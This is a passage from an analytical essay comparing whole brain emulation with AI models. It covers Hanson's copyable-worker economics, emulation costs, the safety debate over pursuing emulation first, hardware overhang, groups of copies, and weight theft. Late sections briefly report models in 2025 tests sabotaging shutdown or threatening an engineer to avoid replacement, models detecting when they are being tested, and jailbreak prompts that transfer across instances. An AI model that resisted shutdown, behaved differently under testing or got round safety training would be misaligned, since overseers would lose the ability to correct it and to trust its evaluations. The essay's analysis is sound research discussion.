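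In 1998, Hanson answered the charge that his forecast was crazy by arguing that a forecast of farming or industry would have sounded just as fantastic beforehand, and that computer hardware had already been doubling every year or two for decades. This is a fair reply to the charge of absurdity, but it doesn't address bottlenecks. Computers grew that fast while they were a small part of an economy that supplied everything else they needed. Hanson himself writes in the paper that fast-growing processes almost always slow down once they are limited by the size of the whole economy.

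Replying to Caplan in the comments at Econlib, Yudkowsky asked which piece of infrastructure no amount of technology could double in a year. That is a good defence of yearly doubling, but not of monthly doubling. When another reader asked what the emulations would produce, Hanson answered that they would mostly produce computers, energy, cooling and buildings for more emulations. Fast doubling is easier to believe if factories only have to keep making the same few products, though such growth would be a poor measure of anyone's standard of living.

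Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a different curve to similar historical data, in which growth speeds up continuously instead of in jumps. The model's median forecast is that world output becomes infinite in 2047. Roodman doesn't take that literally, but argues that economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than the steady growth of the past two centuries. This gives some support to the idea that growth could speed up again, but not to a doubling time of weeks in particular.

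### Three kinds of assumption

Hanson's conclusions depend on three quite different kinds of premise.

| Kind of premise | Examples | What has to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About any copyable worker | Train one worker and copy it many times; the wage falls to the cost of another copy | Some software can do the job, and its owners compete |
| About human minds in software | Fatigue, loyalty, leisure, retirement, families of copies | The workers are faithful emulations |
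| About cost | A copy costs less than a human worker; running it faster costs proportionally more; other AI is still weak | Hardware is cheap, and emulation arrives early enough |

Most of *The Age of Em* is about the second kind. Hanson expected most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. Members would trust one another more than identical twins do, and the clan would borrow money and accept legal liability as a unit. Emulations would work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. "Spurs", copies that start in the morning and end or retire by the evening, would do most of the work. Other copies would grow inflexible with experience and have to retire within a few subjective centuries.

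Caplan's best objection is that employers who can choose anyone to copy will choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, so there is little point in describing how emulations fall in love. Caplan also expected owners to treat emulations as slaves and to motivate them with threats. Hanson replies in his book that employers in advanced industries rarely use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't work well. Caplan thought this missed the obvious reason, that free workers can quit. Fear was very effective at motivating Stalin's nuclear scientists, who couldn't quit.

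Hanson then read about the economics of slavery and reported in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that he still couldn't find a reason why all emulations would be slaves, let alone slaves too docile to have human personalities. In his book, he adds that owning a worker brings little profit when wages barely cover the cost of hardware. His case about docility is weaker, because in 2008 he himself suggested that the machine population might consist of trillions of copies of a few very docile minds.

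None of this affects the wage argument, which holds whatever the workers' temperament and applies equally to language models. A language model doesn't tire or need a pension. Companies retire old models because better ones are available, not because experience has made the old ones inflexible.

### What an hour of emulation would cost

Copying can lower wages only if a copy costs less than the person it replaces. According to the 2026 memo forecasting that general AI would arrive long before emulation, running a human emulation at human speed would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. These rent for about $2 an hour each, so the emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour.

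The memo's author worked with Anthropic's Claude, which wrote most of the appendices that contain the calculation, and describes the estimates as rough. The inputs are easy enough to check. The main one is memory, because the chips have to hold the state of every synapse:

$$\frac{2\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}}{8\times10^{10}\ \text{bytes per chip}} = 25{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

The memo rounds this to 20,000 chips. The two-petabyte figure assumes leaving out a large share of the weakest synapses, which nobody has tried in a realistic brain model. Keeping them all would raise the cost from about $40,000 an hour to $80,000, and leaving out more could lower it to $20,000. Arithmetic hardly affects the cost, since about 5,000 chips could handle it. But the whole estimate assumes an event-driven program. The memo estimates that a program that updated every synapse at every step would need 400,000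 to 1 million chips, even with some savings on memory reads. That would cost $800,000 to $2 million an hour.

| Worker | Cost of an hour's work |
| --- | --- |
| Senior professional | $200 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 |
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 |

The middle row uses the memo's estimate that the same chips might run an emulation up to five times faster than a person. Even at that speed, the emulation would cost 40 times as much as the person. At these prices no investor would pay for a single copy, and Hanson's process would never start. In 2008 he suggested that the first copy might cost only millions of dollars and the millionth perhaps thousands, but at around $30,000 a chip, the hardware for one emulation would cost $600 million.

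Prices will fall, but an emulation at human speed has to become 200 times cheaper to match a $200 professional. That would take about ten years if costs halved every 16 months, as Kurzweil found for computing power. It would take about 28 years if they fell only as fast as the price of ordinary memory, which dropped roughly tenfold between 2007 and 2019. In his book, Hanson allows "perhaps a century" for emulations to become cheap, so today's prices don't refute his forecast.

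Hanson's assumption about speed is harder to defend. He gives 1,000 times human speed as typical in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*. According to the memo, even ten times is unlikely on this hardware, because thousands of chips have to exchange signals at every 0.1-millisecond step.

A bigger problem is that emulations would have to compete with other AI. A 2,000-word document is about 3,000 tokens, which a leading language model produces for 3 to 9 cents at prices of $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much. The language model may need many more tokens for reasoning and revision, but even with 100 times as many, it would still cost less than $10.

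### AI workers that companies can copy

Recent economic writing about AI uses Hanson's argument without the brains. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace people in every task, including physical ones. Barnett, who has bet against Hanson on emulation, agrees with him about what copying does to pay. With $L$ for labour and $K$ for capital, the wage in Barnett's model is:

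$$w = a\,A\,L^{a-1}K^{b}$$

If $a$ is 0.6 and $b$ is 0.4, a tenfold increase in labour from AI lowers the wage by 60% when nothing else changes. If factories, roads and other capital also grow tenfold, the wage doesn't change. Barnett's argument therefore depends on an input that investment can't expand. In the short run this might be infrastructure, since the world's computing power doubles every few years and nobody could double America's railways that fast. In the long run it is land and energy. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and $b$ is 0.3, the same tenfold growth in labour and capital lowers the wage by about 21%.

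Better technology could offset a fall of that size for many years, and Barnett thinks it may well do so. He puts the chance that human wages drop below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He calls these guesses, but his reasoning is more careful than Hanson's in 1994 because he shows what has to stay scarce. Barnett also answers the common reply that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. Comparative advantage guarantees them some useful work to trade, but the pay could still be too low to buy food.

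Copyable AI is also getting cheaper much faster than Hanson assumed. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, as chips get about 1.5 times better and algorithms about 3 times more efficient. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. An emulation would benefit from the better chips but much less from the better algorithms, because its program must keep matching a particular brain.

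Putting a fourfold yearly fall into Hanson's 2001 formula makes the economy double every five months, but this is not a reliable forecast. The same formula implies that an economy in which machines can't yet replace people should already be growing by 8.6% a year, while the world economy grows by around 3%. One reason for the gap may be that AI is still a small part of all computing.

Genewein and colleagues expect routine mental work to become a commodity, while tasks that still need people slow down the rest. This is close to Hanson's version with some jobs reserved for humans, except that he reserved them because customers preferred people, not because AI couldn't do them. Hanson counted a billion copies of a human-level worker as a billion workers, which was enough to transform the economy. Genewein and colleagues go further and list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes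 to superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than a large human organisation. If the trends of the past decade lasted another ten years, each AI system running today could multiply into more copies than there are people. They warn that much of the extra computing power may go to bigger models or to research instead, so the number of workers could grow far more slowly.

### Which predictions anyone can check

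Hanson's predictions about selling copyable labour have held up well. In 1994 he expected sellers to charge more than the running cost to recover a large initial training cost, and to worry about stolen copies. In 2008 he expected owners to train a few machines intensively and then copy the best. AI companies do all of this. Prices are also falling, as his wage formula predicts. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the price of reaching a fixed test score fell 5- to 13-fold a year from 2023. Better chips and algorithms explain some of that fall, so it can't all be attributed to competition between copies.

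His growth forecasts have done worse. The 2001 paper cites a projection that the economy would start doubling every one to two years, with a median date of about 2025. That hasn't happened, although a median date leaves a 50% chance that it happens later. The preferred 1998 model failed a fairer test. Its formula implies that world output should have doubled in about 13 years at the start of this century, with the doubling time eventually falling to six years. According to Roodman, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

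The forecast of collapsing wages is still untested. In Hanson's model, machines raise wages while they do only a few jobs and lower them once they can do most. Decades of rising wages therefore fit equally well with his model and with the view that machines will always create enough good jobs for people. The two views' predictions differ only when AI can replace workers across most of the economy.

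*The Age of Em* also assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive, so demand for emulations stays high for a long time. This can't be confirmed until an emulation exists, but language models have already made it very unlikely. If the assumption is wrong, there may never be a society of emulations in which to test the book's predictions about clans or subjective centuries of work before retirement. Companies can already do something roughly equivalent to using spurs, by starting a copy of an AI agent for one task and shutting it down an hour later. This requires only cheap copying, so it isn't evidence for Hanson's predictions about human minds.

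## Arguments that emulation would be the safer or the more dangerous path

Nobody knows how to guarantee that a powerful AI's goals will match people's, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem. Emulation seemed to offer a way around it, since a faithful copy of a decent person should have the same values. Some people therefore wanted emulation to come first, whether or not they expected it to. Others thought that trying to make it come first would increase the danger.

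### The case for emulation first

In 2017 Eth asked how a programmer would explicitly specify a value such as fairness or happiness, and argued that an emulation wouldn't need its values specified this way. Mistakes might also matter less, Eth argued, because brains tolerate small disturbances and psychiatrists already know how to recognise antisocial tendencies in a human mind. Eth added that even a malicious emulation would start out as one more human-level being among seven billion people, none of whom had been able to take over the world.

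Eth expected de novo AI to follow emulation and to be the greater danger, but hoped that emulated researchers would handle it better than biological ones. A project could choose clever and ethical people, run their emulations at high speed, and give them subjective years to work on alignment. The emulations could also supply the human feedback that developers use to train AI, much faster than ordinary people can.

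This plan depends on who gets uploaded. Eth thought early emulations would be more ethical than the average person, because more people would want to upload someone more ethical than themselves than someone less ethical. But once emulations became cheap workers, employers would choose which ones to use based on profit. In Hanson's emulation economy, workers would be careful and law-abiding, but fierce competition might lead firms to neglect safety.

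A 2011 mailing-list post, *Isn't Bostrom seriously bordering on the reactionary?*, gives another reason to want emulation. Owners could get more brainpower by running more copies or running them faster, but making each emulation cleverer would be slow. A single agent would therefore be unlikely to gain a large lead over everyone else.

By 2023, progress in AI had made the question more urgent. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes a meeting of about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire, who discussed whether a concerted effort could speed up emulation enough to matter. It calls emulation "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", and lists three conditions for the strategy to work:

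- General AI must not arrive very soon.
- A concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation a great deal.
- The effort must not create other serious risks.

Participants suggested that emulations might help supervise AI systems and take part in their training. The winning project proposals received grants of $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, which suggests that the strategy had little funding.

Sixty people met again the next year in Berkeley. Rao (2024), in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*, reports that a group planning a new roadmap thought emulation could produce entities that were "aligned by default" and had superhuman abilities. Participants gave ballpark figures of $2 billion to $4 billion and ten years for a high-fidelity human emulation. The 2025 estimate of $100 billion for a human connectome alone makes that cost look far too low. For a lo-fi copy of a person,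 Rao gives seven years in one place and up to twenty in another.

### The danger of stopping halfway

Bostrom considered brain-inspired AI the least safe of the three types. Eth explains the reasoning with a J-shaped curve of safety against similarity to the human brain. Borrowing a little from the brain makes a design messier, so its makers find it harder to give it the values they want. Only a design very close to a real brain also gets human safeguards such as compassion. Brain-inspired AI is at the bottom of the curve because it is messy and lacks those safeguards. The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on measurements, since none of the three types existed to be measured.

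A push for emulation as the safest type of AI could produce the most dangerous type, brain-inspired AI, if partial results from emulation research are enough to build it. In The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that even a successful project would probably pass through a crude stage that produced a "distorted human-ish mind", and that the work would probably spill over into brain-inspired AI before that stage. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that solving nearly all the problems of emulation would be very good, but that solving roughly 5% to 95% of them would be quite bad, and that a research programme that makes progress is much more likely to end up in that range.

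Eth accepted the danger and proposed funding only technologies that help emulation more than they help brain-inspired AI. The leading candidate was a nanoscale probe that could record activity inside living synapses. The reasoning was that emulation needs detailed measurements, while brain-inspired AI needs concepts. However, scientists often get their concepts from detailed measurements, and Eth also said that such probes would advance the neuroscience behind brain-inspired AI.

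The harm may be small anyway. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 memo, estimates how far $100 million of emulation research would bring AI forward. It assumes that neuroscience contributes 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million is about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience:

$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365\ \text{days} \approx 0.8\ \text{days}$$

An average like this could hide a small chance of a very important discovery, but even a 20% chance per decade of one that brought AI forward by five years would only raise the 3% to 10%, and the answer to under three days. Someone who thinks that current AI methods will soon stall, and that the missing idea will come from studying the brain, should use a larger number.

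### One transition or two

Bostrom's other main objection was that emulation would only postpone the arrival of de novo AI, which he expected to be more powerful in the end. Going straight to de novo AI means surviving one dangerous transition, while going through emulation means surviving two. Let $e$ be the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and $a$ the chance that the later arrival of de novo AI does, if the world has survived until then. The total risk is:

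$$R = 1 - (1 - e)(1 - a)$$

The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Path | Risk from emulation | Risk from de novo AI | Total risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to de novo AI | None | 20% | 20% |
| Emulation first, with no effect on AI risk | 5% | 20% | 24% |
| Emulation first, halving AI risk | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |

With these numbers, emulation is worth having first if it lowers the later risk from 20% to below about 15.8%. That is a modest requirement, so we can't conclude much from the fact that there are two transitions.

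Brain-inspired AI changes the sum. Suppose it carries a 40% risk, and a push for emulation sometimes produces it instead. Cases where de novo AI still arrives first can be ignored, because the push makes no difference to the risk there. Among the remaining cases, let $q$ be the share that end in brain-inspired AI. The push breaks even when:

$$0.145\,(1 - q) + 0.40\,q = 0.20, \qquad q \approx 0.22$$

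So the push increases the total risk if it produces brain-inspired AI in more than about 22% of the cases where it changes which technology comes first. On these figures, a funder would need to be fairly confident that the push would lead to emulation instead.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom gave several reasons why emulations might make the later transition to AI safer. He thought the transition would be less explosive in a world that already had many fast minds, and that the people controlling the AI would be closer to it in ability. The leading emulation project might also be far enough ahead of its rivals to develop AI without much interference. He was unsure of the overall effect, but thought the case for promoting emulation was better for someone who doubted that ordinary humans could solve the control problem and who expected emulation and AI to arrive at about the same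 time.

The benefit also depends on how fast the emulations run. Eth relied on Hanson's figure of 1,000 times human speed, at which a subjective century of safety research takes about five weeks. At the memo's limit of about five times human speed, it would take 20 years.

### Whether a copied person would be safe

*3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics, argues that emulations would not be aligned because people aren't. People have human desires but often don't care about other people's, which is why societies have police and locks. Joseph Stalin had human values in the same sense that an emulation would. An emulation that could copy and upgrade itself would also escape many of the limits that restrain ordinary people. The essay concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and that people should align an AI first so that it can police the uploads.

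That conclusion seems too strong. People are not fully trustworthy, but their faults are familiar, and most can live together under laws. The essay is much more convincing about a single upload with unchecked power than about a varied group whose members can restrain one another. A commenter on *3. Uploading* suggested that researchers could monitor and edit an emulation, since they could read and change every part of it. The commenter admitted that this would mean enslaving and experimenting on a humanlike mind.

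An emulation might also fail to be the person it was meant to copy. The memo notes that common antidepressants change emotional processing, that some sedatives impair memory, and that a variant of one enzyme affects cognitive style. Yet people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can still think and speak. The memo concludes from this that moment-to-moment signalling is robust, while the slower processes that change synapses are sensitive to small errors. Eth was therefore probably right that a slightly inaccurate emulation would work, but probably wrong that it would stay the same person. Its personality could drift over weeks or months, and a psychiatric interview on the first day wouldn't detect that.

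*Superintelligence 27* reports Bostrom's related point that preserving a person's values might require a more accurate copy than making a useful worker. An obviously deranged emulation would be a tragedy, but probably not a danger to the world, because nobody would put it in charge of anything. An emulation that did excellent work but had lost some of its conscience would be much more worrying.

Even a perfect copy would live in conditions no person has faced. At the 2024 workshop, Maria Avramidou of Oxford argued that emulations would start with human values but that selection would then act on those values. Rao reports her view that the direction of the drift would depend on the environment, which people could shape to reward cooperation with humans. People would then have to design a whole society's incentives instead of a machine's values, which may be no easier. Upgrading is another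 difficulty, because if a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, making that person far more intelligent could alter it much more.

### The 2026 memo's strategic conclusions

According to the memo on the AI transition, emulation will probably arrive a year or more after general AI, even if superintelligent AI does the research. Tests on animals are hard to skip, because a project that scanned a brain without recording an important molecule couldn't scan that brain again.

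The memo considers three ways in which emulations might still make AI safer:

- **Copying trusted people.** Each copy would cost far more to run than a person or an AI. The memo estimates that 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run about 20 emulations.
- **Upgrading an emulation into an aligned superintelligence.** Everyone else would have to stop improving AI systems that were already better and easier to improve.
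- **Studying an emulation as a working example of human values.** Researchers can already interview and observe living people without killing them.

It also gives reasons to doubt that an emulation would be more trustworthy than an AI, including that researchers can see much more of what happens inside a language model. That is a good point about biological people but a weaker one about emulations, because researchers could also inspect every variable in an emulation. They would have more practice with language models, though, and could redesign them more freely.

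The memo therefore sees a role for emulation mainly in a world where governments have agreed to a moratorium on further AI development. It estimates what $100 million spent before general AI arrives would achieve in that world. The money would bring emulation forward by about 0.3 months in a project lasting 12. This matters only if the moratorium would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If it has the same chance of collapsing in every month, the chance of a collapse in that short window is at most:

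$$\frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.9\%$$

The memo uses 0.3%, since the moratorium is unlikely to have exactly the lifespan that makes the window matter most. It then allows a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all and a 10% chance that the world could agree to a moratorium if so. In that case, having emulations in time would cut the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster by 10 percentage points. The total benefit is:

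$$0.003 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 \times 0.10 = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

That is three chances in a million of preventing such a disaster. According to the memo, $10 million might be worth spending for this purpose, $100 million probably is not, and $1 billion would be considerably worse value. Every number in the calculation is a guess, and raising both 10% chances to 30% would make the estimated benefit nine times larger. The judgement that emulations won't matter without a moratorium is much firmer, because it depends mainly on their arriving late and costing too much.

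### The case for funding the research anyway

Supporters' best reply is that emulation research could make AI safer even if it never produces an emulation. Andrew Payne of E11 Bio told the 2024 workshop that wiring maps could help researchers study the circuits behind social instincts, which might show AI designers how to build something similar. Payne has a stake in this argument because E11 Bio develops brain-mapping tools, but others agree. A commenter on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* mostly accepted its argument but made an exception for whole-brain mapping, and said certain mapping projects were among the things that excited them most.

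This reply avoids most of the memo's objections, because knowledge about social instincts could arrive decades before a human emulation. The memo says that any useful findings about reward circuits or the formation of values would come long before a finished emulation. Those findings could also correct the lack of compassion that put brain-inspired AI at the bottom of the J-curve. Partial progress carries some danger here too. Rao lists the risk of building a system that understands people's feelings without sharing them, which would make it a better manipulator. The reply is also an argument for one branch of neuroscience, so someone could accept it and still give up on emulation as a safety strategy.

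Schons argues that an emulation could help scientists study disease and consciousness, whichever kind of AI came first. Scientists can manipulate a computer model much more freely than a living brain, and an emulation would also be biologically realistic.

### After language models

The plan to get emulation first now requires AI development to stop for a long time. Workshop participants hoped for a crash programme, but no one has produced anything close to a human emulation, and Bostrom's condition that the two technologies should arrive close together no longer holds. Objections to the plan have also lost some of their force, because emulation research can hardly cause AI to overtake emulation when AI is already far ahead.

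Language models also seem to change the problem of specifying human values. They can discuss what is fair in a new situation, although nobody wrote down a definition of fairness for them, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing on the subject. According to the memo, they already encode "a rich model of human values and moral reasoning". If so, training on text provided part of the human-likeness expected from emulation, at far lower cost and without scanning a brain. The J-curve excluded this possibility because it was based on the assumption that a machine could have human values built in only if it closely resembled a brain.

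But someone can know what people value without caring about it, as swindlers do. Human writing also records the thoughts of both cruel and kind people, so a model trained on it can imitate either. Which kind it resembles depends heavily on how its developers train it afterwards.

Comparisons with brain scans suggest that a language model's skill with words doesn't depend on closely resembling the brain, which is evidence against assuming that the model works like a person inside. These results concern language rather than morality, so they don't rule out humanlike values. But they mean that humanlike conversation is a poor guarantee of humanlike behaviour in situations the training didn't cover. A faithful emulation would give a better guarantee, if anyone could build one and show that it was faithful.

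It is no longer obvious whether de novo AI or brain-inspired AI would be harder to align. When Bostrom ranked the three types, he assumed that people could design de novo AI carefully enough to understand it. But the contents of language models come mostly from training, and these models have much of the messiness that he feared in brain-inspired AI.

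## Risk arguments from copying and speed, applied to AI models

People hoped emulations would be safe because they would be human. The risk arguments in this section start from the fact that emulations would also be software, which an owner can copy or speed up and a thief can steal. AI models are software too, but each argument also needs a premise about hardware, motives or experience. Some of these premises fit an emulation much better than a language model.

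### Hardware overhang

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines the claim that human-level AI will arrive within about two decades after cheap computers match the brain. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of their talk, argues that the effect of the first human-level AI depends on whether hardware or software arrives last.

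If hardware arrives last, the first such AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as hardware does. If software arrives last, the makers will have far more computing power than one copy needs (a hardware overhang) and can run a great many copies at once. Salamon (2011) pointed out that they could also run the AI much faster than a human brain. Sandberg concluded that an early arrival would be gradual and a late one sudden. The same applied to emulation if neuroscience delayed it, which is the case that worried Hanson in the 2011 debate.

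Language models have an overhang for a reason this argument leaves out, which is that training a leading model takes a huge cluster of chips, while running one copy takes a small fraction of a chip. A company with the hardware to train the model can therefore run a vast number of copies, even if it bought every chip it could afford. *Counting AGIs* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimates that the hardware used for training could run "millions of instances".

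Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each doing 4×10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and its model needs 4×10<sup>11</sup> operations to produce a token:

$$\frac{10^{5} \times 4\times10^{14}}{4\times10^{11}} = 10^{8}\ \text{tokens a second}, \qquad \frac{10^{8}}{50} = 2\ \text{million copies}$$

Each copy produces 50 tokens a second. The same cluster could run between two and ten emulated people, based on the memo's estimate that each human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips.

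The inputs are realistic. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an October 2025 estimate by a research group that tracks AI trends, assumes that GPT-5 needs 1×10<sup>11</sup> to 6×10<sup>11</sup> operations per token and that chips run at 5 to 30% of their theoretical maximum speed. An H100 can do about 2×10<sup>15</sup> operations per second with 8-bit numbers, so the example assumes 20%. The pessimistic ends of both ranges give about 330,000 copies, and the optimistic ends give 12 million. The cluster isn't especially large either. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later.

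### Why memory lowers the number

The calculation counts only arithmetic, but a working copy also needs memory for its context, the text and results it is working with. In a standard transformer, the chip stores a set of numbers for every token of context and reads them all again to produce the next token. Suppose these take up 100 kilobytes a token and a copy is working on a large program with 200,000 tokens of context:

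$$10^{5}\ \text{bytes} \times 2\times10^{5} = 2\times10^{10}\ \text{bytes, or 20 gigabytes}$$

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for four such copies. At 50 tokens a second, each copy has to read 10<sup>12</sup> bytes a second, and the chip can read only about 3×10<sup>12</sup>, enough for three copies. The cluster can therefore run at most 300,000 copies instead of two million, and fewer once the model itself uses some of the memory. This limit barely affects short conversations. Engineers can also ease it with chips that have more memory and models that compress their context.

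An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* uses memory shipments to calculate how many AI agents could run at once. By this estimate, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on leading models, or billions based on efficient open models.

The number of copies also differs from the number of human workers they could replace. Epoch AI assumes people think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day. The 2-million-copy cluster produces 8.6×10<sup>12</sup> tokens a day, which equals the output of 36 million people by that measure. But GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. At that rate, the cluster does the daily work of 1 million to 11 million people, and only on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's hardware could do the work of 7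 million people, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Fifty tokens a second is about six times Epoch AI's figure for human thought, so even ordinary copies are fast. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. This assumes specialised chips and large improvements in algorithms. Better software could enlarge the overhang without new hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a millionfold gain in effective computing power might mean 1,000 times as many copies, each four times faster and considerably more capable.

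The overhang is therefore real, and much larger for AI models than it would be for emulations. It hasn't yet produced the sudden change Sandberg feared, because companies have run many copies of each model, starting with weak ones. The remaining danger is that a company makes one large improvement and installs it on all its chips within days.

Sandberg's remedy was to develop emulation early, while computers were too slow to run many copies. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) gave the same reason in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* for thinking that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner. Emulations would still spread slowly if they arrived today, but the world already has mass-produced digital workers in the form of AI models.

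### Groups of copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies could work together far more closely than people do. Shulman used "superorganism" for a group of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could do several things that self-interested workers would resist:

- Save an emulation when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards.
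- Teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best performers, and delete the others.
- Test one saved state exhaustively for loyalty, then use only copies of it, deleting each before experience can change its values.

Shulman thought the first method alone might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In a competitive market, that advantage would let superorganisms outbid emulations that refused deletion.

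An emulation might accept deletion as no worse than waking up with no memory of the night before, because it thinks survival requires only that someone psychologically similar carries on. Another might value its own life but give it up as a soldier does, knowing that a copy would take over its projects. Shulman cites a survey in which over a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives being destroyed and exactly copied by a teletransporter. Slightly fewer thought the person dies. The survey makes the first attitude believable, but it is little evidence of how anyone would behave when facing deletion.

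Shulman saw both dangers and benefits in copying and resetting emulations. A ruler could staff a whole police force with copies of one loyal officer and restart them before their loyalty weakened. Two rival countries could use mixed teams of their own trusted copies to inspect each other for treaty violations, then reset the inspectors so they took no secrets home.

The risk argument from copying applies to AI models only if copies with the same weights also share aims, and keep them when they receive different instructions. Bostrom and Shulman's *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) specifies that these aims must be about the world, not about the particular agent who holds them. For example, copies that all want a bridge built have the same goal, but they become rivals if each wants to own it.

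Experiments give mixed evidence on whether groups of language models act as a unit. Models tend to rate their own writing more highly than human judges do. Copies also make similar mistakes, so one that checks another's work may miss the error. But if a user tells one instance to act for a buyer and another to act for a seller, they bargain against each other despite having identical weights. Teams of agents duplicate work and misread each other's messages. These groups fall short of a superorganism, but developers can train models to work together better, and poor coordination today is weak evidence about later models.

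An AI instance normally stops without objecting when its task ends, and its developer can start another from the same weights. In some artificial tests in 2025, however, models sabotaged a shutdown command or threatened an engineer who planned to replace them. This resistance could reflect self-interest, but a member of a superorganism would also resist replacement by a model with different goals, because no copy would be left to pursue the original goals. A more informative test would offer to delete an instance and guarantee that an identical copy would finish its work.

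Shulman's first method applies to language models with a small change. They don't get tired, but their performance can suffer when their context fills with old material, so developers often start a fresh copy with a short summary. The method for testing loyalty works less well for them. Developers can put a model through millions of staged situations, but many recent models can detect when they are probably being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

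Identical copies also share their weaknesses, whereas a trick that works on one human guard may fail on the next. Bostrom and Shulman note that an attacker could experiment on copies of a digital mind until they found a psychological vulnerability, then use it against the whole group. Users already do this with language models, and a prompt that gets round the safety training in one instance of a model often works on every other instance.

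### How much many copies can achieve

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, expected copying to remove much of the work of management. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015*, he suggests that an emulation with 1,000 times the resources could have 1,000 times the capacity because all its copies would share a goal. A human billionaire who leads badly can't turn money into power as easily.

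Shared goals prevent quarrels, but some work still has to be done in sequence. Sandberg made this point about AI research in 2010, when he doubted that 10,000 people could do in one year what 1,000 could do in ten. In a July 2026 report, also listed by Epoch AI, Phil Trammell likewise argues that even with millions of automated researchers, progress may depend on how well their work can be divided and the results combined.

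Research also needs computing power for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the economic version of this objection. With equal weights on research labour $L$ and computing power $C$, both starting at 1, the formula for the pace of progress is:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\rho$ is −0.2 and computing power stays fixed, 1,000 times as many researchers make progress about 10 times faster, and an unlimited number make it 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 times faster. Forethought gives a limit of about 30. If $\rho$ is −0.1, the limit rises to 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024. The formula gives good reason to doubt Eckersley's one-for-one rule, but it is a poor guide to the true limit because nobody has measured $\rho$ for a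 world with millions of AI researchers.

### Theft

Stealing a digital mind gives the thief trained workers, which stealing a factory's blueprints does not. If the mind is a person, the theft is also a kidnapping. Shulman expected the incentive for piracy to be greater than for any existing program, because emulated labour would make up so much of a business's costs. Bostrom and Shulman add that a state's wealth might consist largely of digital minds and be vulnerable to "a single act of digital piracy".

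Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can protect their computers, and developing it openly makes it safer. If thieves can easily take over other people's computing power, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness may make matters worse. They tentatively favoured openness.

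An AI model is much easier to steal than an emulation would be. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A connection that carries a gigabit a second could move it in a little over two hours:

$$\frac{10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8}{10^{9}\ \text{bits a second}} = 8{,}000\ \text{seconds}$$

At the memo's figure of two petabytes, a human emulation would take six months to transfer. The thief could hold the stolen model in the memory of 13 H100s, which cost about $400,000, but would need 25,000 H100s to hold the emulation. Running millions of copies still takes a very large cluster, so a small group that stole the model would gain its skills but not the workforce of copies that its owner can run, while a government with its own data centres would gain both.

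Companies try to protect their models' weights. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that store its weights, so that stealing them would take longer and be easier to notice. The company did not expect its protections to stop the most capable state attackers. Weights can also leak once many people have access to them. Those of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers.

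A rival may not need the weights, because it can train its own model on a leading model's answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both accused Chinese companies of doing this. The resulting copy is imperfect but can have many of the original's skills. Emulation has no close equivalent, because a person's brain can't be reconstructed from their answers.
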